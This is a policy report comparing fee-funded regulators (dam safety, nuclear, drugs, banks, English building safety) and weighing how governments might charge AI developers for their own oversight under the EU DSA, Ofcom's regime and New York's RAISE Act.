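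California's filing fee schedule stayed the same from 1991 until a 2023 law changed it, according to the California Division of Safety of Dams' *Amendments to Filing Fees for Applications Submitted after June 30 2023*. Annual fees cover any shortfall in filing fees, so owners who aren't building anything pay for it. In April 2026 the California Water Commission approved rules to correct this, according to Water News Network's *California Water Commission Approves Updates to State Dam Safety Regulations* (2026). Filing fees would rise with consumer prices every year, and the Department of Water Resources would periodically reset them to match its costs, according to the commission's *Consideration of Department of Water Resources' Dam Safety Regulations* (2026).

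According to the California Division of Safety of Dams' *Dam Safety Regulations* (2026), the public comments on specific rules all concerned fee adjustments and refunds, though the rules also covered enforcement hearings, flood maps and phased permits. People who pay for a regulator watch what it charges, which can discourage waste but can also make the regulator reluctant to ask for staff it needs.

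### Legislators still decide how many people to hire

The fees go into a separate Dam Safety Fund, but under section 6308 of the California Water Code, the department can spend the money only "upon appropriation by the Legislature". The Legislative Analyst's Office had recommended this requirement in 2003 so that legislators could keep control of the programme. Fee income is safer than general tax revenue because legislators can't simply spend it on schools. But even when owners have paid enough to employ another engineer, the division can't hire one unless legislators approve the spending.

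The formula reinforces this because it starts with the posts that legislators have already approved in the state budget. If they approve too few, the fee will recover the cost of only those posts. Tapia told the commission that some owners thought the division had discretion over its budget, "and we really don't."

The budget of California's dam safety programme rose from a proposed $8.8 million in 2003–04 to $20.9 million in 2019–20, while consumer prices rose by about 39%. That is real growth of about 3.4% a year, compared with about 2% a year for all state programmes together in the decade to 2023. Under the 2004 law, annual fees rose only with the cost of living, so most of the real growth probably came after 2017. By then California had both a new fee formula and a frightening failure to respond to, and their effects are hard to separate. The fees must have helped, though, because they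 let legislators add duties without taking money from another service.

The growth didn't continue automatically. After inflation, the $24 million budget of 2023 was slightly smaller than the 2019–20 budget, as one would expect from a fee that follows costs.

The evidence on staffing is less encouraging than the evidence on money. California's engineers already inspected dams every year in 2003, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office, so the fees had no large backlog of routine visits to clear, and the gap was in other work. Thirteen years after fees replaced taxes, the investigators of the Oroville failure found heavy workloads at the state regulator. The department has also said it has not used its penalties partly because it lacks enforcement staff, even though the annual fee can pay for enforcement. Fees gave California a dependable way to pay for the posts that legislators approved,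 but legislators still had to approve enough posts and the department had to fill them.

### What hydropower owners pay

FERC, the hydropower regulator, also recovers its costs from the companies it regulates. It charged private licence holders $66.1 million for fiscal year 2019, according to its *Assessment Table for Actual Administrative Charges* (2020), which is more than three times the cost of California's programme in 2019–20. But these charges also pay for licensing hydropower projects, which involves a lot of work unrelated to dam safety, so they aren't a fair guide to how many dams each FERC inspector covers.

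FERC bases each project's bill on how much power it can produce and how much it generates, up to a maximum of about $1.6 million. Nine projects were billed the maximum, and together they accounted for 22% of the total. The bill depends roughly on the owner's income and has little to do with danger, so the owner of an old dam with a small power station will pay little even if thousands of people live below it.

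This matters less if the regulator can spend the money where the danger is greatest. But secure funding for the regulator doesn't help a dam owner pay for repairs, as Edenville's spillways showed.

### Owners who can't pay

A fee that a water company can easily afford can be a serious expense for a farmer. In 2003, private individuals and businesses other than utilities owned about 36% of the dams California regulated, and most of those dams were on farms and ranches. California law limits the fee for farm dams and small private dams to 20% of the normal rate, according to FindLaw's 2026 text.

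Many other owners said they couldn't afford the fee increases after Oroville, and Tapia considered their reasons valid. Some served poor communities, some had reservoirs that earned nothing, and some had already signed long-term power contracts at a fixed price. Proposition 218, a state constitutional measure, also restricted how public agencies could raise their own charges. But Tapia thought the department had no clear authority to offer more discounts, because other owners would have to make up the difference.

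The existing discounts may already raise other owners' fees. Read literally, the formula sets the rate per foot as if nearly every dam owner will pay in full, then lets some pay a fifth of the full fee. The yearly correction would add the shortfall to the next year's bills. A bill in the California Legislature (2019) would have reduced the fee for irrigation districts with 500 or fewer ratepayers, but current law has no such provision. The state could have funded a discount like that from taxes, helping small owners without raising anyone else's fee.

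### Low fees in Oregon and a choice for Michigan

Oregon and New Hampshire charge by hazard class instead of height, and much less than California:

| State | Low hazard | Significant hazard | High hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | $120 | $230 | $790 |
| New Hampshire (2019) | $400 | $750 | $1,500 |

New Hampshire puts its dam fees in a fund that it can use only for dam inspections, according to the state's environment department (NHDES 2020). Oregon's fees cover about a quarter of its dam safety budget, according to the Oregon Water Resources Department's *Dam Safety Annual Fees*. They pay for 0.95 of a full-time post, split between two engineers, and for some travel and outside engineering work.

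A hazard-based fee has the advantage that income rises when new houses move a dam into a higher class, but it may not rise enough. An Oregon dam that goes from low to high hazard brings in another $670 a year. At Michigan's cost of about $150,000 per post, that pays for roughly one person-day, while ASDSO's manual allows four for a single inspection. The dam's owner also has to pay the higher fee even though somebody else built the houses.

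Oregon expects its fees to fall $78,000 to $250,000 short in 2025–2029, with the higher figure including a reserve. The department says it may have to leave vacancies unfilled or cut posts, and puts the loss at a quarter to half of one full-time post. Yet an increase of 11% to 36% would close the gap, which means $13 to $43 more a year for a low-hazard dam and $87 to $284 for a high-hazard one. The difficulty is that Oregon's fees are in statute and the department brings changes to legislators only every four years. California's yearly correction would deal with a shortfall of that size without a vote. (Collecting the money is less of a problem, since Oregon can put a lien on the land of an owner who doesn't pay, under Oregon Administrative Rules' *OAR 690-020-0026*.)

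Michigan's 2026 dam safety bills also led to a dispute over registration fees. The bills require owners to keep emergency plans, contact details and operating procedures, according to Hermani. State staff will presumably have to check at least some of these. A full dam safety team would cost $1.9 million a year, an average of about $1,800 for each of the state's 1,069 regulated dams.

Michigan has 93 high-hazard dams. Depending on how many of its other dams are in the significant-hazard class, fees at Oregon's rates would cover 10% to 16% of the cost, and fees at New Hampshire's rates would cover 28% to 46%. A modest registration fee could pay for a few engineers and give them some protection from budget cuts. Michigan would still need taxes to pay for most of the team, unless legislators charged well over $1,000 a year for an ordinary low-hazard dam.

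## Fees on regulated firms in nuclear power, medicines, banking and building

American regulators of nuclear plants, medicines and banks raise far more money from fees than any dam programme gets, and the firms can afford to pay. But the fees haven't reliably produced enough staff. In 2026 the nuclear regulator had to collect $10 million more in fees than the year before, with about 121 fewer people doing its direct work. England's Building Safety Regulator can bill developers for every hour it spends on an application, but in August 2025 it typically took more than three times as long as the law allows to approve a new building.

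Critics also worry that a regulator paid by firms will come to serve those firms. The evidence for this is strongest where firms can bargain over what their fees buy or switch to another regulator.

### Nuclear plants: secure money, fewer people

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, apart from some activities Congress has excluded. For fiscal year 2026 Congress gave it $971.5 million, and $818.8 million of that had to come from fees, according to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

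The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges companies by the hour for work on their applications and inspections, which brings in about $188 million. Annual fees cover the rest. The annual fee for each operating power reactor is $5,554,000, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*.

The NRC sets its hourly rate by adding up the pay of its direct staff and the cost of supporting them, subtracting some other receipts, and dividing the result by the hours those staff will spend on direct work. In 2026 the rate was $337, and the NRC expected 1,481 direct hours from each of them. One employee's year therefore costs the industry about $499,000, more than three times what Michigan expected to spend on a dam safety post. Much of the difference is probably overhead, because the NRC's rate also covers managers, offices and its inspector general.

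This formula protects the budget but not the number of staff. The hourly rate that companies paid rose from $318 mainly because the NRC had fewer direct staff over whom to spread its costs. Most of the 121 had resigned, many under a government-wide scheme to shrink the federal workforce. A change in which activities count explains some of the fall in direct staff.

Taxpayers cover the $10.4 million that the NRC doesn't collect from small businesses and the $13.7 million it doesn't collect from nonprofit educational institutions. This arrangement is better than the one in California, where discounts for small dams may raise other owners' bills.

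Congress decides the total, but in May 2025 the president issued an executive order requiring the NRC to set fixed deadlines for its decisions and to enforce them by capping its hourly fees. The caps took effect in August 2026 for reviews that end in a final safety evaluation. If a review costs more than its cap, other licence holders will presumably pay the difference through their annual fees. The caps could lead the NRC to rush reviews, although the agency expects them to make it more efficient.

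Since the late 1970s, the NRC has also stationed its own inspectors at nuclear power plants, normally at least two per site. It moves them on after some years so that they don't grow too close to the operator. Inspectors who work at a plant every day can see routine lapses that a visitor would miss, but they can still miss a serious defect. Those at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio missed a hole that leaking acid was eating through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. When workers found it in March 2002, only a thin inner lining was left to hold the pressure.

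### Medicines: more reviewers and shorter waits

By 1992 Congress was worried about the backlog of drug applications at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*. The act let the FDA charge a fee for each application, plus yearly fees for factories and for drugs with no generic competitor. The FDA could spend the money only on reviewing drugs and biological products such as vaccines.

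The law was also meant to stop Congress from replacing tax money with fees. The FDA could collect the fees only if it kept spending at least as much tax money on reviews as it had in 1992, adjusted for inflation. The American Action Forum's *Primer Prescription Drug User Fee Agreement* calls this rule "a key guardrail".

Congress's audit office reported the results ten years later, in GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002):

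| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reviewing drugs and biological products (FTE) | 1,277 in 1992 | 2,346 in 2000 |
| All other FDA staff (FTE) | 7,736 in 1992 | 6,571 in 2000 |
| Median approval time, standard drugs | 27 months in 1993 | 14 months in 2001 |
| Median approval time, priority drugs | 21 months in 1993 | 6 months in 2001 |
| Standard applications approved in the first round of review | 54% in 1998 | 37% in 2001 |
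| Share of review spending paid by fees | 7% in 1993 | Nearly 50% in 2001 |

The number of reviewers grew by 84% in eight years, or about 8% a year. The extra staff probably account for much of the gain in speed. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and Smith, 2003) studied 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews took 3.3 months less for every 100 additional staff. At that rate, 1,069 more reviewers would have cut 35 months from a 27-month process, so the rate can't have held throughout the expansion, and the first few hundred reviewers presumably helped most.

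Other FDA programmes funded part of this success. Between 1992 and 2000 the agency gained reviewers, but its total staff fell slightly and its other programmes, including food and medical devices, lost 15% of their people. The guardrail contributed to the losses. FDA officials couldn't tell until the end of the year exactly how much tax money they had spent on reviews, and they would have lost the fees if they had spent too little, so they exceeded the required minimum every year, usually by 3% to 10%. Congress also did not fund about $250 million of pay rises between 1994 and 2001. Officials took that money from programmes without fees, and inspections of medical device factories fell.

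Fee income was not perfectly steady either. Between 1998 and 2002 the FDA collected about $57 million less than it had forecast because companies submitted fewer applications than expected. Its workload rose anyway, and it had to use fees saved from earlier years to keep its reviewers.

The approval times also slightly overstate the programme's success. The FDA's targets are deadlines for finishing a round of review, and officials can meet them by sending the company a letter that lists the remaining problems. Another round begins when the company answers. As the targets tightened, more applications went through several rounds. For standard drugs with a new active ingredient, median approval time rose from about 13 months in 1998 to about 20 months in 2001.

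### Did the deadlines make drugs less safe?

GAO's figures show that the share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose, fell or barely changed after the fees began, depending on the years compared. Of the drugs the FDA approved in the eight years before the fees, 3.10% were later withdrawn, compared with 3.47% of those approved in the following eight years. But within those later eight years, the share rose from 1.56% of drugs approved in 1993–1996 to 5.34% of those approved in 1997–2000.

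The low withdrawal rate in the first four years makes it hard to blame the fees themselves. Congress renewed them in 1997 with tighter deadlines, so the timing is consistent with rushed reviews causing the harm. But this is weak evidence because, as the FDA itself objected, it withdraws so few drugs that a handful can change the rate. GAO added that some drugs left the market because doctors and patients had misused them, or because of side effects too rare for a trial to detect.

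In a later study, Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and two colleagues found that drug approvals after 1992 clustered in the two months before a deadline, a pattern absent from the previous four decades, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). Drugs approved in those two months were 5.5 times as likely as others to be withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times as likely to receive the most serious safety warnings, according to Insurance Journal's *Riskier Drugs Tied to Faster U.S. Approval, Industry Financing* (2008).

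Those ratios are based on few withdrawals, and FDA staff disputed the data. Drugs approved just before a deadline might also be harder cases than those approved early, though the hardest cases would presumably run past the deadline. The clustering is still difficult to explain unless the deadlines affected when officials approved drugs. The study is a better argument against rigid deadlines than against fees, since Congress could impose the same deadlines on an agency funded by taxes.

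Faster approval also helps patients who need the drug, and that benefit could justify a few more withdrawals. Withdrawal rates and approval times are not enough to determine whether it does.

### Banks: no yearly vote, and still too few examiners

American bank supervisors don't have to ask Congress for money each year. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, bills each bank twice a year according to its assets. Larger banks pay less per dollar of assets, and banks in poor condition pay a surcharge. The Comptroller decides how to spend the money. The Federal Reserve relies mainly on its own income, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) on the premiums that banks pay to insure deposits.

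These agencies don't depend on yearly appropriations, but they have still run short of inspectors. Reviews of two large banks that failed in March 2023 found that thin supervisory staffing was a factor in both failures. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank reported that the Fed's supervisory staff had shrunk by 3% between 2016 and 2022 while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%. The FDIC's review of Signature Bank found that the agency had struggled for years to fill the team assigned to the bank.

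Both agencies could have raised more money without a vote in Congress, but they either didn't decide to hire enough people or couldn't find them. An agency can also lose examiners for reasons unrelated to its income, as had already happened when the savings and loan supervisors refused to move to Dallas.

### England's Building Safety Regulator had to wait for its staff

Parliament created the Building Safety Regulator (BSR) after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people. Since October 2023 developers and landlords have needed its approval before they start most building work on residential buildings in England that are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. The law gives the regulator 12 weeks to decide on a new building and eight to decide on work to an existing one.

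Under the Building Safety Regulator's charging scheme (2026), an applicant pays £195 at the start, £156 for every hour the regulator's staff work and the cost of any outside specialists. An inspector who billed 1,481 hours a year, the figure the NRC uses, would bring in about £231,000. But the regulator earns that only after it has hired the inspector and the inspector has done the work, so an hourly fee is a poor way to pay for building a team, though it can keep an existing one going.

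The regulator's first staffing plan was also badly wrong. In written evidence to Parliament, the Building Safety Regulator said it had planned to borrow specialists from councils, fire services and private firms, who would do more than three-quarters of the work on each application. In practice its own staff did most of the work. Assembling a team took five to six weeks on average, which was nearly half the time allowed for a new building and most of the time allowed for an existing one. Each application took much longer than planned, and the regulator received more applications for existing buildings than it had planned for.

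Other problems came from outside the regulator. About 40% of applications failed the first check, often because they lacked information the law requires. When one private building control company collapsed and another failed to register, the regulator suddenly had to take over 50 partly or nearly finished towers and did not have years of their construction records.

By August 2025 the median approval time for a new building was 43 weeks (Housing Today, 2026). A House of Lords committee heard repeated complaints of decisions taking more than nine months and concluded that the delays were holding up the removal of dangerous cladding (Tuahene, 2025, *Delays caused by Building Safety Regulator approvals leave leaseholders unsafe, say Lords*). When work can't start without a permit, a shortage of reviewers can leave people living with dangers the regulator is meant to remove.

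The government then paid for more staff. The regulator grew from 360 employees in June 2025 to nearly 500 in March 2026, according to the written answers of two ministers, Taylor (2025) and Dixon (2026), both titled *Building Safety Regulator: Staff*. It also brought its specialist teams in-house. The improvement was large but incomplete, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026), which covers the 12 weeks to November 1, 2026:

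| Type of work | Legal limit | Median time | Decisions in 12 weeks | Cases waiting | Time to clear them at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings and conversions | 12 weeks | 20 weeks | 42 | 183 | 52 weeks |
| Removing cladding and similar repairs | 8 weeks | 32 weeks | 122 | 292 | 29 weeks |
| Internal refurbishment | 8 weeks | 30 weeks | 218 | 1,116 | 61 weeks |

The last column, a simple division, suggests that the median times are too optimistic for someone applying now, because they cover only cases the regulator has decided. Part of the queue for new buildings is temporary, because developers hurried to apply before a new levy began on October 1. The refurbishment queue is more worrying, because the regulator received 470 applications in the 12 weeks and decided 218. Even if 40% of the new applications failed the first check, the other 282 would still outnumber the decisions,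 so the queue would have grown.

The regulator's targets for March 2027 are to decide straightforward cases within 18 weeks for new buildings and 12 weeks for cladding work (Building Safety Regulator, 2026). Both are longer than the law allows. More money alone may not close the gap, because England is short of qualified inspectors. The regulator told Parliament that higher pay could simply draw specialists away from the councils and fire services it works with. The government has responded by funding training for up to 700 more inspectors (*£70m funding to address building safety professional shortages*).

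Approvals have become much more common as well as faster. The share of applications for new buildings that succeeded rose from 39% in August 2025 to 95% in the latest period, far above the regulator's target of 65% by March 2027. The regulator emphasises better applications and closer contact with applicants, and it now approves some projects on condition that the developer settles minor points later. These changes could plausibly explain the rise, but an approval rate can't show whether designs improved or scrutiny weakened, and the regulator hadn't yet published its promised figures on enforcement. If standards did slip, the government's target of 1.5 million new homes would be a likelier cause than the fees, which applicants owe whether or not they succeed.

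### Does a regulator come to serve the firms that pay it?

Drug companies must pay the FDA's fees to sell new drugs in the United States, but they have a say in what they get for the money. The FDA's authority to collect the fees lapses every five years unless Congress renews it, and before each renewal the agency negotiates a letter of performance goals with the industry. No law makes the FDA meet its deadlines, but Congress has linked renewal to the agency's record of meeting them, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Because the fees pay a large share of its reviewers, the FDA has a strong reason to reach a deal.

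The present law expires on September 30, 2027, and the proposed renewal would run through fiscal year 2032, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. In its minutes of a March 24 finance meeting during the 2026 talks, the FDA (2026) listed eight of its own officials, seven industry representatives and nobody else. At another session, industry representatives proposed changes to the agency's draft wording of a goal, according to FDA minutes. BIO (2026), a trade association for biotechnology companies, calls itself "a lead industry negotiator" of the agreement.

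Patient and consumer groups had a separate series of meetings with the FDA. At the sixth, on April 20, officials gave consumer groups an overview of the proposed agreement and heard their concerns about transparency and public health (FDA, 2026). At the seventh, a half-hour meeting on May 20, officials confirmed that the talks with industry were over (FDA, 2026). These groups could comment, and they can still lobby Congress, but they did not take part in the talks where the FDA and industry settled the text.

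The goals have reflected what companies want, mostly speed and access to officials. Under the 1997 renewal, the FDA promised to answer a company's meeting request within 14 days and to hold the most important meetings within 60. GAO found that a typical meeting during a drug's clinical trials involved 17 reviewers, and that a thorough one could take 125 to 545 staff hours, including preparation. The FDA scheduled 1,361 meetings in 2001. If all of them had been that thorough, they would have taken the full working time of 91 to 396 people, or 4% to 17% of the review staff.

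That time wasn't necessarily wasted, since early advice can prevent a badly designed trial. But it left less time for other work, and GAO found that some reviewers may have skipped training to meet the goals. Until 2002 the fees also couldn't pay for safety monitoring of drugs after approval. The 2002 renewal set aside about $71 million over five years for it. Companies had influenced which work the agency did. This form of capture is milder than getting bad drugs approved, and there is much better evidence that it happened.

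Banks have had a stronger form of influence because they could change supervisors. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, gave up its national bank charter and moved from the Comptroller to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which supervised savings banks and had a reputation for a lighter touch. That office got its revenue from fees on the institutions it supervised. The largest of these, Washington Mutual, supplied 12% to 15% of that revenue, according to a Senate investigation published in 2011. The investigators found that the office's examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over five years without forcing it to correct them. Washington Mutual's collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history.

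This looks like capture through fees, but two institutions can't prove it. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) had a much better test, because federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so it could compare how both treated the same bank. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The result fits the objection to fees, since state supervisors generally charge these banks for supervision and federal ones don't. But the paper traced the state supervisors' leniency mainly to concern for the local economy and partly to thinner resources, and found no support for self-interest as the cause.

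Davis-Besse also suggests that a regulator's sympathy for a firm can do harm even when the two aren't bargaining over fees. In late 2001 NRC staff prepared an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that sparing the owner the cost of an early shutdown was a large part of the reason. The owner would have owed its annual fee either way. Michigan's dam programme, funded mostly by taxpayers, was also lenient with owners for decades. Abolishing fees wouldn't remove a regulator's reluctance to impose large costs on a company or a town.

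### Rules that limit the influence of fees

A fee gives a firm the least influence when the firm must pay it to one particular regulator. Congress moved banking towards this arrangement after the financial crisis, when it abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision and restricted charter changes by troubled banks. A healthy bank can still switch between a state and a national charter. If an AI developer can choose its auditor, as it can in Illinois, the auditor has none of the protection that limits on switching give bank supervisors.

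Setting the rate by a published formula also helps, because an NRC inspector can't offer a plant a lower annual fee and a plant can't get one by threatening to complain. Companies can comment on the calculation each year, which is useful because they have good reason to look for mistakes. Legislators still choose the total, as they do with California's dam fees, and the 2025 executive order shows how a president can attach new conditions to the money.

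The FDA's experience suggests that performance goals should be kept out of the fee negotiation. A legislature could set them after hearing from companies and patients on equal terms, and could make the power to charge fees permanent so that it doesn't depend on meeting deadlines. The legislature would then lose the chance to revise the law at each renewal. Congress used the 2002 renewal to loosen the spending rule that had hurt the FDA's other programmes and to add money for safety monitoring. A regular independent review could prompt such changes without putting reviewers' salaries at risk. Any goals should also cover the quality of decisions, because a regulator judged only on speed can improve its figures by sending out more letters.

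Fees may even make a regulator more independent of politicians. The chair of the House of Lords committee that examines regulators wrote in PoliticsHome (2024) that the committee feared politicisation and wanted more regulators to raise their own money. The bank supervisors have come closest to funding themselves, and their staffing suggests that, as a safeguard, somebody outside the agency should check each year whether it has enough people for its workload.

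The table compares the four fee regimes with dam programmes that rely on taxes.

| Regulator | Source of money | Stability | Speed of growth | Independence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax-funded dam programmes | Appropriations | Low; legislators can cut it partway through a year | Slow, except after disasters | Owners don't pay, but legislators control the budget | Michigan had two engineers for 1,069 dams |
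| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Hourly and annual fees for nearly all costs | High once Congress sets the budget | Direct staff fell by about 121 in 2026 | Firms can't bargain over rates; Congress and the president set terms | Davis-Besse kept running with a damaged reactor lid |
| FDA drug review | Fees on applications, factories and products, plus taxes | Fairly high for five years, then needs renewal | Review staff grew about 8% a year from 1992 to 2000 | Industry negotiates the performance goals | Other FDA programmes lost 15% of their staff; deadlines may have harmed safety |
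| Bank supervisors | Charges by size, insurance premiums or own income | High, with no yearly vote | Federal Reserve supervisory staff fell 3% from 2016 to 2022 | Strong towards Congress, weaker where banks can switch | Washington Mutual's supervisor found problems but didn't force repairs |
| Building Safety Regulator | Hourly fees, plus government money for expansion | Moderate; fees depend on applications | Nearly 40% in nine months, once the government paid | Applicants can't choose another regulator; ministers want more homes | Median of 43 weeks for new buildings against a limit of 12 |

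## Charging AI developers for their own oversight

From January 1, 2027, New York will make large AI developers pay for the state office that oversees them. The EU and Britain already charge big online platforms for their own supervision, so governments have some experience billing technology firms. The fees are small for companies of this size. A levy of 0.1% on OpenAI's revenue alone would raise about $50 million a year, five times CAISI's budget. The harder problem is writing the formula. Under the EU's formula, a loss-making AI company can owe nothing, and platforms have been challenging the formula in court since 2024.

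### The EU's fee on large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess the risks they create, undergo independent audits and pay the European Commission an annual supervisory fee (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out the method. Each year the Commission estimates the next year's supervision costs and divides them among the services according to how many EU users each has and how many days of the year the strict rules applied to it. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide profit. If the cap reduces one company's bill, the others make up the difference until they reach their own caps. The Commission later adjusts a future year's fees for any difference between its estimate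 and what it spent.

In 2024 the Commission charged €58.2 million for the work it planned to do in 2025, but it spent only €42.6 million, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Here too, secure funding didn't bring in staff on time. Staff costs were 28% below the estimate, mainly because 80 recruits arrived later than planned. The surplus of €15.7 million will reduce what companies pay for 2027.

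Still, about 138 full-time-equivalent staff worked on DSA supervision in 2025, or nearly six for each of the 24 services then covered. The AI Office's compliance and safety teams had 72 people for more than 30 companies. The fee could explain the difference, but so could the DSA regime's greater age and different duties. However, the Commission could expand its DSA staff at the platforms' expense, while the AI Office's next 38 posts depend on the EU budget.

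### Why a court annulled the bills

In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the 2023 fee decisions for TikTok and for Meta's Facebook and Instagram. Foo reports in *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate* that the companies had argued that a flawed method made their fees disproportionate. The Commission had estimated user numbers from data supplied by two outside firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, because platforms count their users differently and some keep the figures confidential.

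In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court ruled that the Commission had put its detailed method in the wrong place. The court had no objection to a common method, but the law required the details to be in a delegated act, a type of regulation that the European Parliament and the member governments can block. The Commission had instead attached them to each company's bill. It argued that a very detailed regulation might need updating every year, but this did not persuade the judges.

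The companies got no refund. The court kept the fees in force for up to 12 months after its judgment becomes final, because immediate repayment could have left the Commission without money for supervision. The Commission appealed both rulings, according to MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026), so the 12 months had not begun by March 2026. By then, 11 fee cases were pending, including challenges by Google, Amazon and Zalando, but every company had paid its latest bill on time.

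Anyone drafting an AI levy should set out the whole calculation in law before the regulator sends the first bill, including whose figures count when the regulator and a company disagree. Otherwise, American courts might order the regulator to refund the money.

### ChatGPT joins the list

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA, and ChatGPT must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). It is the first AI chatbot to be designated and had 159 million reported monthly users in the EU, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026).

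OpenAI may still pay little or nothing, because the cap depends on profit. If ChatGPT's share of the latest €54.8 million total were 5%, or about €2.7 million, OpenAI would need a worldwide profit of about €5.5 billion before it had to pay in full. If it made a loss, it would owe nothing, and companies such as Google could have to pay for their competitor's supervision.

A profit cap makes sense for a struggling business, but it works badly for an AI developer that loses money because it is spending heavily on larger models, since that spending probably makes its audits harder. The money also pays only for supervision under the DSA, which covers areas such as illegal content, elections and the protection of children, so it can't pay for the AI Office to test a model for dangerous abilities.

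### Britain charges by revenue

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, sent its first online-safety invoices in October 2026. A company pays if it earns at least £250 million a year worldwide from the parts of its services that the Online Safety Act covers, such as search results and content posted by users. Companies that earn less than £10 million of that from British users are exempt. Ofcom divides its costs by the payers' combined revenue, so everyone pays the same percentage, according to Ofcom's *Online safety fees* (2025). It carries any surplus or shortfall into the next year.

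Ofcom had indicated a rate of 0.02% to 0.03%, according to Taylor Wessing's *UK Online Safety Act fees regime kicks off* (2026). At that rate, a company at the threshold would pay £50,000 to £75,000. Companies pay even if they make a loss, so this method avoids the DSA's main weakness.

Ofcom's fees have taken a lot of paperwork, though. More than 40 companies notified Ofcom that they might owe fees, and it had to send some of them formal demands for information because they hadn't properly explained their services or how they calculated their revenue. A company must separate its regulated revenue from the rest, and a large technology firm can do that in many ways. An AI levy would raise the same problem at Google, which sells AI both as a separate product and as part of its search engine.

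Ofcom also didn't send its first invoices until about three years after Parliament passed the Act, so it needed other money while it hired staff and wrote the rules. A new AI audit body would need a public grant or loan for the same reason.

### New York will bill AI developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took its final form when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the Department of Financial Services will collect reports of serious safety incidents, which are normally due within 72 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries, usually every three months, of the risks from models they use internally.

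The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large frontier developers to cover all direct and indirect costs of administering it. As in Illinois, a large developer is one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models take more than 10^26 operations to train.

Each company owes a "pro rata" share, but the Act doesn't define the proportion. If five developers split the cost of a $10 million office equally, each would pay $2 million. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.004% for one with $50 billion. If the shares followed revenue, the larger company would pay 100 times as much as the smaller one. The office can write rules to implement the Act, and it should define the shares before it sends the first bills.

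If a company doesn't pay, the office can levy an amount equal to what it owes, which would be a weak penalty if it only recovered the debt. A stronger incentive is that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without paying its share. The office mainly receives and reviews reports, so the fee won't fund an audit, but it could pay for staff who can tell when a report is misleading.

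### No similar fee in the EU's AI Act or in Washington

The EU's AI Act has no supervisory fee like the DSA's. The Commission can fine model developers, but fines are a poor way to pay salaries because a successful regulator may collect very few. An article of the DSA requires its fee, so the AI Office would probably need an amendment to the AI Act to charge one. The Commission also had no plans for a supervisory fee under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition among large platforms, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee*.

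No federal law in the United States requires AI audits, so the federal government has no mandatory audits to charge developers for. CAISI could try to bill developers for its voluntary tests, but they could then stop volunteering.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support, according to ABC News. This suggests that at least one developer would rather have a capable federal tester than a weak one, though asking for a larger public budget is different from offering to pay a fee. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) and called for compulsory outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. CAISSI couldn't do much of that on its present budget, so a bill based on the plan would need to identify a source of money as well as set out duties.

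### The trouble with an opt-in fee

In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit private auditors and assign them to AI developers. Developers that chose to join would pay fees to support the auditors, including new firms entering the market. Because payment would go through the clearinghouse, an auditor wouldn't have to please one developer to win its next contract.

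An opt-in fee should be easier to pass than a compulsory one, but a developer with something to hide can stay out, and one that dislikes its first audit can leave. Departures would also raise the cost for the developers that remain. In the middle estimate of the AI audit workload, building and maintaining tests takes 27% of the person-days, and that work doesn't shrink when a developer leaves. If five developers shared the costs equally and two left, the other three would each pay about 18% more.

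Membership would have to offer something developers want. For example, a government could buy AI systems only from members, or a state could accept the clearinghouse's audit as proof of compliance. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, so joining might cost a developer there little extra. But the developer could keep hiring its own auditor, as the Illinois law allows.

### What 0.1% would buy

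Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. A 0.1% levy on that would raise $50 million. If OpenAI passed the whole cost on to customers, a $20 subscription would rise by two cents. Even Britain's indicated rate of 0.02% to 0.03%, applied to all of OpenAI's revenue, would raise $10 million to $15 million, at least as much as CAISSI receives.

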